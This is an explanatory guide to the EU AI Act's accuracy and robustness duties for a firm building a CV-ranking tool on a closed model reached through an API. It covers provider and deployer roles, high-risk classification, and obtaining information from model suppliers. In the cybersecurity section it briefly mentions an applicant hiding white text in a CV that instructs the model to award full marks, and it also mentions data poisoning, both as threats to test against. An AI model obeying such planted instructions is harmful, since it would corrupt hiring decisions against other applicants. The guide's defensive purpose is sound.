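# Meeting the EU AI Act's accuracy and robustness duties with a closed AI model reached through an API

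## The rules and what an API shows

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 legislators amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's most demanding rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores exams. Among them, Article 15 requires the firm that provides such a system to make it accurate and robust, and to keep it so while it is in use.

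Many of these firms do not build the AI model at the core of their product. They send text to a model that another company runs and receive text back through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The model is often closed, meaning its owner does not release its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The firm must then give regulators evidence about a component that it cannot inspect and that the owner can change.

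### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, as Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service describes in the briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). How strict the rules are depends on risk for a system and on capability for a general-purpose model.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans the worst practices, regulates high-risk systems in detail, imposes transparency duties on a further group and sets no rules for the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment under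 those laws. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometric identification.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Chapter V of the Act covers them, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. These include documenting the model and passing some information to the firms that build on it. Chapter V doesn't require a model to be accurate at any particular task, and such a requirement would be hard to write for a model with so many uses. Accuracy at ranking shop assistants, for example, becomes a legal question only when someone builds a system to do that.

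### A tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a firm sells employers a tool that ranks applications for entry-level shop jobs. For each applicant, the tool sends a closed model the CV and a fixed prompt that describes the job, sets out the criteria and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The tool then sorts the applicants by score and shows the list to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview.

This tool is high-risk because it scores and ranks job applicants. Annex III covers AI for recruitment, which includes analysing and filtering job applications, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a nearly identical product, which compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters a score or a "top 5". The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary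 input to their decision. It exempts software that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database, since that is a narrow procedural task. The examples appear to come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) and their companion chapters, which the Commission published for comment. Details of borderline cases may therefore change, but the classification of a tool that scores and ranks applicants is unlikely to.

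Four of the Act's terms recur throughout the subject, and the example gives each a place.

The *provider* of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. Here that is the firm selling the tool. Under the Act, the company that runs the closed model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model. Below, "model provider" means the company with the model, and "integrator" means the firm that builds on it. The Act's term for an integrator is "downstream provider".

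In the Act, a *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, in this case the retail chain doing the hiring. Software engineers often use the word differently, for the firm that builds and launches a product. A deployer's duties are lighter than a provider's.

*Conformity assessment* is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15. The provider must complete it before selling the system or putting it into use. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessment body. The firm with the ranking tool therefore assesses its own system, and nobody else has to see the evidence before the first sale, though a national authority can demand it afterwards.

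That evidence goes into the *technical documentation*, a file that must have at least the contents listed in Annex IV. The provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. A small integrator must still meet the same accuracy and robustness requirements.

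### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July and changed dozens of provisions, but not the wording of Article 15, which has five paragraphs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with insertions and deletions marked, shows none in that article. The European Commission's *Article 15* page also has the same wording as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which already includes the new dates.

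**Paragraph 1** contains the general duty. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The paragraph sets no numerical threshold, and the Act's list of definitions covers neither accuracy nor robustness. Article 8 ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The integrator in the example must therefore decide what counts as a good ranking of applicants for shop jobs, and what test result is acceptable, before it runs the compliance test.

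The second half of the paragraph is harder for a firm that relies on someone else's model, because it requires consistent performance over the whole lifecycle, not only at release. If the model provider replaces or adjusts the model a year later, the firm must still keep performance consistent, although it made no change itself.

**Paragraph 2** applies to the Commission rather than providers. The Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others, to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Integrators have few of these to use so far. In EU product law, the detail usually comes from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the standards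 bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. An integrator that measures accuracy today therefore has to choose its own method and be ready to defend it.

**Paragraph 3** requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover robustness and cybersecurity, and must give both the level that the provider tested and the level that "can be expected", along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must include performance for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. So a retail chain that buys the ranking tool should receive a figure that will still be accurate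 next spring. The integrator can measure the tool's current performance, but whether the figure holds until then depends partly on what the model provider does in the meantime.

**Paragraph 4** covers robustness. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. This reads as stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, and the Act does not explain how the two fit together. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. In the example, the errors include a CV whose two columns the software merges into nonsense, a request that times out, and an answer that contains a sentence instead of a score. A simple fail-safe would pass such an application to the recruiter unranked, with a notice,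 instead of putting it at the bottom of the list.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. The ranking tool as described does not learn. It would come close to learning if the firm began pasting previously successful applicants into the prompt as examples of good candidates, because the tool's past rankings would then influence its future ones.

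**Paragraph 5** covers cybersecurity, meaning resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack specific to AI. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. A job applicant who hides white text in a CV telling the model to award full marks is trying something close to this, and the integrator can test for it. Another is data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data. This happens inside the model provider's business, where the integrator can't see it.

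The amendment added Article 42(3), which covers high-risk systems that fall within the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A system that fulfils that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not those for accuracy or robustness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions of Article 15, and in those of Article 55, which applies to certain general-purpose models. An integrator must comply with Article 15 itself and depends on its supplier to comply with Article 55.

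### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union cited the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may also limit how individual requirements apply, including Article 15, where the law covering the product protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

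Article 15 will not apply to the ranking tool until December 2027, but data protection and anti-discrimination law already bind both its provider and the employers who buy it.

Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2) as amended, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The accompanying recital extends this exemption to later copies, so if the firm lawfully sells one copy of its tool in 2027, further copies of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital does not address a tool whose own code stays the same while the model behind the API changes. A firm that relies on the exemption would therefore depend on an unsettled legal point and on a model that it does not control.

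### What a customer sees through an API

For each call from the ranking tool, the firm's server sends the name of a model, the fixed prompt, the text of the CV and a few settings, such as a limit on the length of the answer. The model provider's software may add its own instructions before the prompt and run the text through filters. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The firm receives the answer, usually with a token count and the name of the model.

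Some APIs also return log probabilities. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Suppose two applicants both score 72, and the model writes the score as a single token. For the first applicant, the log probability of "72" is −0.05, a probability of about 0.95. For the second, it is −0.69, or about 0.5, and the next most likely score is "58" at −1.2, or about 0.3. The recruiter sees equal scores, but the second applicant might well score fourteen points lower if the same request were sent again. The log probabilities don't show whether either score is deserved.

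Everything else stays with the model provider. The integrator cannot examine the weights or keep a copy of them, so it cannot go on running a version that the model provider has withdrawn. It cannot search the training data for the CVs in a public test collection, and if they were there, a good result on that collection would prove little. The model provider's hidden instructions and filters can alter an answer without any change to the weights. The serving software, which runs the model on the model provider's machines, can also alter answers, for instance when engineers store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Some model providers also withhold some or all of the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

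The model's name is limited evidence of which model is running. It may be an alias, which the model provider can point to a newer version, or a dated snapshot, which is meant to stay the same. In both cases the model provider assigns the name, and the customer cannot directly check what runs behind it. If the ranking tool starts to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, the firm can confirm this by sending the same CVs again and comparing the results. It cannot tell from the scores alone whether the cause was new weights, a new hidden instruction or a change in the serving software.

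## Decide whose duties they are

Article 15 makes the provider of a high-risk AI system responsible for its accuracy and robustness, although people often assign that duty to the deployer. Article 26 gives the deployer a different and shorter list of duties. In the example, the firm that sells the ranking tool is responsible for its accuracy, while the retail chain that buys it must use it properly. The company that runs the closed model has no duties under Article 15 unless it also provides a high-risk system of its own.

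Some deployers make the opposite mistake and conclude that they have no duties under the Act. An adviser to such companies describes this misconception under the heading "That is the vendor's job" in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### What Article 26 asks of deployers

Deciding whose duties they are starts with the provider's instructions for use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows them. If the instructions for the ranking tool cover only English and German CVs for entry-level shop jobs, the retail chain may not run Polish CVs through it and then blame the vendor for the result.

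*Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists the other main duties. The chain must assign competent people to oversee the tool and give them the support they need. It must look after the quality of the data it feeds in and monitor the tool while it is in use. It must also keep the logs the tool generates, as far as it controls them, for at least six months.

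If the chain has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay and suspend its use of the tool. After a serious incident, which could include a pattern of unlawful discrimination against disabled applicants, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

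An employer must also tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A separate paragraph covers job applicants, who are not yet workers, by requiring deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

None of this requires the chain to measure accuracy. But the chain learns things the integrator can't see, such as which highly ranked applicants turned out to be good at the job, and its monitoring duty includes passing relevant information back to the provider.

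### Is the use high-risk?

Four questions, taken in order, determine who the provider is: whether the use is high-risk, whether an exception applies, whose name is on the system, and whether anyone has changed it since. If the use is not high-risk, neither Article 15 nor Article 26 applies.

For the uses in Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation taken together, so cautious wording in a contract doesn't override broader claims in a brochure. Human involvement makes no difference at this stage, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

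Those guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened to comments until 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from it, so a firm that classifies its system differently should record its reasons.

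### Does the Article 6(3) exception apply?

Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if its intended task is limited in one of four ways. The draft's examples, most of them from recruitment, show how modest such a task has to be:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system schedules interviews, or checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register.
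- **Improving the result of work that a person has already completed.** The system flags errors or contradictions in a finished assessment without changing its conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system audits earlier hiring decisions on anonymised data and has no part in current ones.
- **Preparing for an assessment.** The system converts the file formats of applications, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them.

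A ranking tool doesn't fit any of these. The European Commission takes the view that scoring or ranking input goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that a system that evaluates the individual case does more than prepare for the assessment. Human involvement can count only as evidence of how limited the system's task is, so a provider cannot qualify for the exception by adding a mandatory human click at the end.

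A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Under the draft guidelines, processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their likely performance at work. Sorting people by age or height alone is not necessarily profiling, but scoring a CV for suitability clearly is, so the ranking tool would be high-risk even if it met one of the four conditions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that AI systems for recruitment usually profile people in some way, so the exception will rarely apply to them.

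Under the draft, splitting the tool up would not make the exception available for its parts, because components whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person form one system. Suppose the integrator makes one call to the model to extract each applicant's years of experience and another to turn the extracted facts into a score. The extraction step looks procedural on its own, but it belongs to the same system as the scoring step, so the exception does not cover it.

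A provider that relies on the exception does not have to meet the duties in Chapter III, including Article 15. However, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), it must explain in a written assessment why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, a step that the 2026 amendment simplifies. The authorities can reject the assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

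### Whose name is on the system, and who has changed it?

A company can become a system's provider by putting it into service as well as by selling it under its own name. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use, so a retail chain that writes its own ranking software is both provider and deployer.

Companies that begin as users can become providers. Article 25(1), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over all the provider's obligations.

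Under point (a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for example if a recruitment agency resells the ranking tool under its own brand. Point (a) lets the agency and the original provider allocate the obligations differently by contract, but points (b) and (c) contain no such wording.

Under point (b), whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and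 performance data it was never validated on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr thinks they would probably count as a substantial modification and make the retailer the provider.

Under point (c), a company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classed as high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk, even if it doesn't change the software. This expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots.

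In all three situations the original provider stops being the provider of that system, although it may have to help the new provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should give more detailed examples.

### Four cases

The firm in the example is the provider of a high-risk system because it developed the tool, sells it under its own name and intends it for a listed use to which no exception applies. Schnurr reaches the same result for a nearly identical product, a recruiting tool that sends CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose system through an API. Schnurr relies on point (c), because the company gave a high-risk purpose to a system that had none. The ordinary definition of a provider seems to apply more directly when a firm builds a new product around a bare model. The firm has the same duties under Article 15 on either reading, but the reading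 may affect what help it can demand from the model's owner.

An employer that buys this tool and uses it as instructed is a deployer, but its position becomes less certain as it adapts the tool. Schnurr considers one employer that extends such a tool from entry-level jobs to every vacancy it advertises, and another that uses the integrator's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Neither has added data or code, yet both may have changed the risk, and Schnurr treats both cases as open questions. Much depends on what the integrator originally assessed. If it tested and documented the ranking tool across the whole range of weights that the settings page allows, an employer that adjusts the weights is making a change the integrator foresaw. If it assessed the tool only for shop jobs, an employer that ranks applicants for accounting jobs has at least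 ignored the instructions and may have become a provider. An integrator can therefore help its customers remain deployers by locking any setting it has not tested.

Suppose an employer buys nothing and instead pastes a job description and forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. This is a listed use, and the chatbot profiles the applicants, so the exception does not apply. At first sight, the employer becomes the provider under point (c), because it gave a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It would then have all the integrator's duties, including testing and declaring accuracy, even if it used the chatbot for only an afternoon.

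Under the draft guidelines, however, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this a potentially high bar, since many suppliers openly market their general-purpose products for HR and recruitment. On this reading, the chatbot company could be the provider and the employer only a deployer.

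Whether the employer is the provider therefore depends on the chatbot company's documents. If they clearly rule out hiring throughout, the employer is the provider. If they advertise hiring, the employer has a good argument that it did not change the system's intended purpose. Relying on that argument would be unwise, though, because the rule is still in draft and point (c) covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which might refer to what the chatbot company actually did rather than what it should have done. A deployer must also follow the instructions for use, and a chatbot whose maker never assessed it for recruitment is unlikely to have adequate instructions for ranking applicants. An employer in this position should plan as if it were the provider, or stop ranking CVs this way.

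The hardest case is an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant, which people in HR use only to summarise CVs before they read and rank the applications themselves. Schnurr finds it "less clear" whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to trigger point (c). The draft guidelines support both readings. They treat a purely descriptive analysis of applications as preparatory, and suggest that software which displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use. But a summary does alter the history, and a model that mentions a career break in one CV but omits it from another has influenced what the recruiter knows, even if the summaries contain no opinion.

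An employer is probably not the provider of a high-risk system if it uses the assistant only for plain summaries and its recruiters still read the CVs. The summaries contain no evaluation, so there is no profiling, and they do not decide who advances. The answer changes once staff ask the assistant for a table comparing candidates' strengths or a note on who fits the job, and it changes completely if recruiters stop reading the CVs. Since staff can request an evaluation by adding one sentence to a prompt, the employer needs a written rule about permitted uses and a way to check that staff follow it. A short record of why it considers summaries exempt would also be sensible, although the Act places the duty to write one on providers.

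Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the series in which the paper appears, so its concern about burdens on business is unsurprising, but the legal gap it identifies is real. A bought high-risk tool comes with a conformity assessment that records its purpose, so later uses can be compared with that record, but a general assistant has no such record. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance in particular on what happens when staff gradually start using an assistant for a high-risk purpose without any decision by their employer, or when an assistant that can plan and use other software takes a step towards ranking candidates although nobody has given it that purpose.

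### When the integrator also becomes a provider of the model

An integrator can become the provider of a system without taking on duties for the underlying model. The duties in Chapter V stay with the model provider unless the integrator significantly changes the model itself. The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it on more examples so that its weights change. Some model providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights.

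In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this applies when the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) used to train the original.

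Customers of a closed model often can't find out how much compute was used to train it. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of a fixed number. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, that number is 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, the number is 10^23, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22.

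Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these thresholds. If an integrator fine-tunes a model on 10,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times, it trains on 30 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (one learned number), so a model that uses 200 billion parameters would need about 3.6 × 10^19 operations. That is about 90,000 times below the threshold for a model with systemic risk and about 900 times below the lower threshold. Even an integrator that exceeded a threshold would have Chapter V duties only for its own modification.

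Prompting a model or connecting it to a database of job descriptions uses no training compute and leaves the weights unchanged, so neither step can make a company a model provider under this test. Either can still make it the provider of a *system*, as the chatbot case shows, because that depends on the system's purpose. Fine-tuning that leaves the integrator far below the compute threshold can still matter a great deal under Article 15. For example, training on ten thousand past applications may teach the model the employer's old prejudices along with its standards.

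### Who checks the provider's work

Article 43 determines which conformity assessment the provider of a high-risk system must carry out. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, this is a self-assessment called internal control.

Internal control, set out in Annex VI, has three parts. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system complies with Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking (the EU's label for products that meet its rules) and registers the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the declaration, marking and registration among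 the provider's duties. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance.

For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or similar Commission specifications, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires, which often involves a notified body.

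An outside assessor might not solve the problem of a closed model. If other ways of verifying compliance are insufficient, Annex VII allows a notified body to demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. An integrator that reaches the model only through an API cannot provide that access.

The integrator with the ranking tool will not face that demand before it sells, but its file still has to cover the model. Annex IV requires the provider to describe any third-party pre-trained systems or tools and how it used, integrated or modified them. The integrator can record the model's name, the prompt, the settings and its own test results. It does not know first-hand how the model was trained or what changed in the latest version, but the declaration it signs covers the whole system, including the model.

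## Obtain information from the model's provider

An integrator depends on the model provider to disclose facts about the model that the integrator cannot learn from its own tests. Three provisions of the Act support a request for information. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the firms that build on them. Article 25(4) requires an integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on information, technical access and help. Article 25(2) requires the original provider of an AI system to assist a company that turns it into a high-risk one.

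Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Article 25 and the other high-risk duties will apply to the ranking tool from December 2027. A firm that signs an API contract now should still write the Article 25 duties into it, since the contract may run past that date.

### Documentation for every integrator

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duty. A model provider must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to integrate the model, so a firm can ask for it before choosing a model. The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page:

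- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of AI system it can go into
- the acceptable use policies and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions for use
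- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the model provider curated it

Some of this helps in designing the ranking tool. The maximum input size shows whether a ten-page CV fits alongside the prompt, and the description of the data may show whether the model was trained on much German text. But Annex XII does not require the model provider to give accuracy figures for any task or to announce changes to its documentation, so the firm would need to download the file at intervals and compare versions.

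Article 53(1)(a) requires the model provider to record its testing process and evaluation results in a file separate from the documentation it gives integrators. The AI Office (the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI) and national authorities can request this file. An integrator can argue that it should see some of the results too, because documentation without them hardly conveys the model's limitations. But the legislators left evaluation results out of the list of information for integrators, and they made the integrators' documentation subject to trade secrets. The integrator's argument is strong for known weaknesses, which the word "limitations" plainly covers, and weaker for detailed scores.

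The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. The form separates items for integrators from items for authorities. Under the code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), authorities receive their items only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

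Signatories also promise to publish a contact address and to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither made the 14-day promise. Both must still meet the duties in Article 53, but providers that don't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

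### A written agreement

Under the amended text of Article 25(4) published by the European Commission, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The paragraph applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to this list, which settles that models are covered. They probably were before, because the paragraph's exemption for free and open-source suppliers already excluded general-purpose models.

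The duty binds both parties, so an integrator that never seeks an agreement is in breach along with its supplier. The paragraph does not require individual negotiation, so a model provider could probably meet the duty with a standard addendum for all its high-risk customers, provided that the addendum enables them to comply. A clause that only makes the customer responsible for legal compliance would not be enough, because it gives the customer no information or access.

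The Act doesn't list what the agreement must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a second paper for the think tank CERRE, proposes a list for each of the main high-risk requirements. For Article 15, a supplier might disclose:

- average performance, and how much it varies across inputs, over time and between contexts of use
- events that may trigger a decline in performance
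- the test procedures, their scope and possibly the metrics
- possible errors and faults in the supplied component or its surroundings
- vulnerabilities and security safeguards
- updates and patches, as they become available

Schnurr presents these as initial proposals that need refinement, but they cover much of what Annex XII omits. The paper adds two-way channels for reporting problems after release. The firm with the ranking tool could alert the model provider to a fault, and the model provider could warn the firm about a serious incident in another customer's product. The channels would also cover logs. The Act requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate, to the extent they control them, but an integrator usually has no access to logs created on the model provider's side of an API.

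The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements but doesn't have to, and the European Commission's *Recital 90* page states only that the Commission "could" recommend such terms. Guidelines are more likely. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission announced it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026. Schnurr was still calling for guidance in June 2026, and neither the model terms nor the value-chain guidelines appear to have come out by early December.

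Two existing templates can partly substitute for the missing model terms. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) include a clause on third parties that supply providers, but they predate the amendment. The EU's own clauses, which are easy to confuse with the missing terms, are non-binding templates for public organisations that buy AI systems from outside suppliers. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* covers their last update, in March 2025. These clauses would suit a city council buying the ranking tool better than they would suit the firm buying access to the model.

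### Help from the original provider of a system

Article 25(2) is the most specific of the three provisions, but it applies least often. It takes effect when a company becomes the provider of someone else's system, whether by rebranding it, substantially modifying it or giving it a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. Since the amendment, this includes, where relevant:

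- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

An integrator with a closed model needs almost exactly these things. But Article 25(2) concerns AI *systems*, and a model behind an API may not be one. If the ranking tool is a new product built around a bare model, Article 25(2) doesn't apply and the firm must rely on Articles 53 and 25(4). If the firm has instead given a high-risk purpose to an existing general-purpose system, which is how Schnurr's earlier paper reads a similar case, it can use all three provisions. The firm has a better argument for this second reading when the API supplies more than a model, such as an assistant with its own instructions, filters and search tool.

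The duty to cooperate also does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. Model companies therefore have an incentive to exclude hiring from their permitted uses. Doing so frees them from the duty and, if they exclude it consistently, also helps them avoid becoming the provider of a high-risk chatbot under the Commission's draft guidelines. This leaves firms that want to build hiring products with fewer models to choose from.

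### What API terms allow

The integrator should therefore read the supplier's usage policy before it writes any code. The large suppliers' policies in force in late 2025 did not exclude hiring altogether, but they attached different conditions:

| Supplier | Policy on uses such as hiring, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review |
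| Anthropic | Listed CV screening among high-risk uses that needed review by a qualified person and disclosure of the AI's role, but applied these conditions only to consumer-facing products |
| Google | Prohibited automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on individual rights, in areas such as employment, without human supervision |
| Amazon, as a cloud reseller of other companies' models | Required customers to assess the risks of consequential decisions, including hiring, and to add human oversight, testing and other safeguards |

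The ranking tool could probably satisfy all four, because a recruiter decides whom to interview, but the recruiter would have to actually review the applications. If an employer rejected everyone who scored below 50 without reading their CVs, the integrator might breach both its API contract and the Act.

A policy that allows the model to be used in hiring under certain conditions is hard to read as a clear ban on high-risk use, so a supplier with such a policy would struggle to rely on the exception in Article 25(2). Suppliers often revise their policies, so the integrator should save a dated copy of the version it accepted and ask for written confirmation that ranking job applicants is a permitted use.

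Usage policies mostly regulate what the customer does, so a firm has to look in other documents for the provider's own commitments on testing and notice. Contract terms may restrict automated querying or the publication of test results, and the firm should check that it may run its test set as often as it needs to. A separate policy usually covers notice of new versions and retirements, which matters most when the firm uses a fixed model version.

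### How far the duty reaches

Many integrators buy access to a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr describes two ways information could reach them. Every supplier could send it directly to the integrator, or each supplier could collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it along the chain of contracts.

Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and third parties, which favours direct agreements, but Schnurr prefers a chain of agreements. An integrator can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about, and a developer may not know that a hiring tool uses its model. The recital on the value chain also refers to components that the provider itself incorporates into its system, which fits a duty limited to direct suppliers.

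The Act largely leaves open, however, what a cloud company that resells a model must obtain from the developer, as Schnurr acknowledges. If the reseller's contract with the developer doesn't cover test results, the reseller has none to pass on. An integrator that uses a reseller should therefore ask it to promise specific information and to say which items it already has. But Article 53(1)(b) obliges the developer, as the model's provider, to make Annex XII documentation available to integrators, and the article doesn't mention a contract. So an integrator can request this documentation directly from the developer, even if it pays only the reseller.

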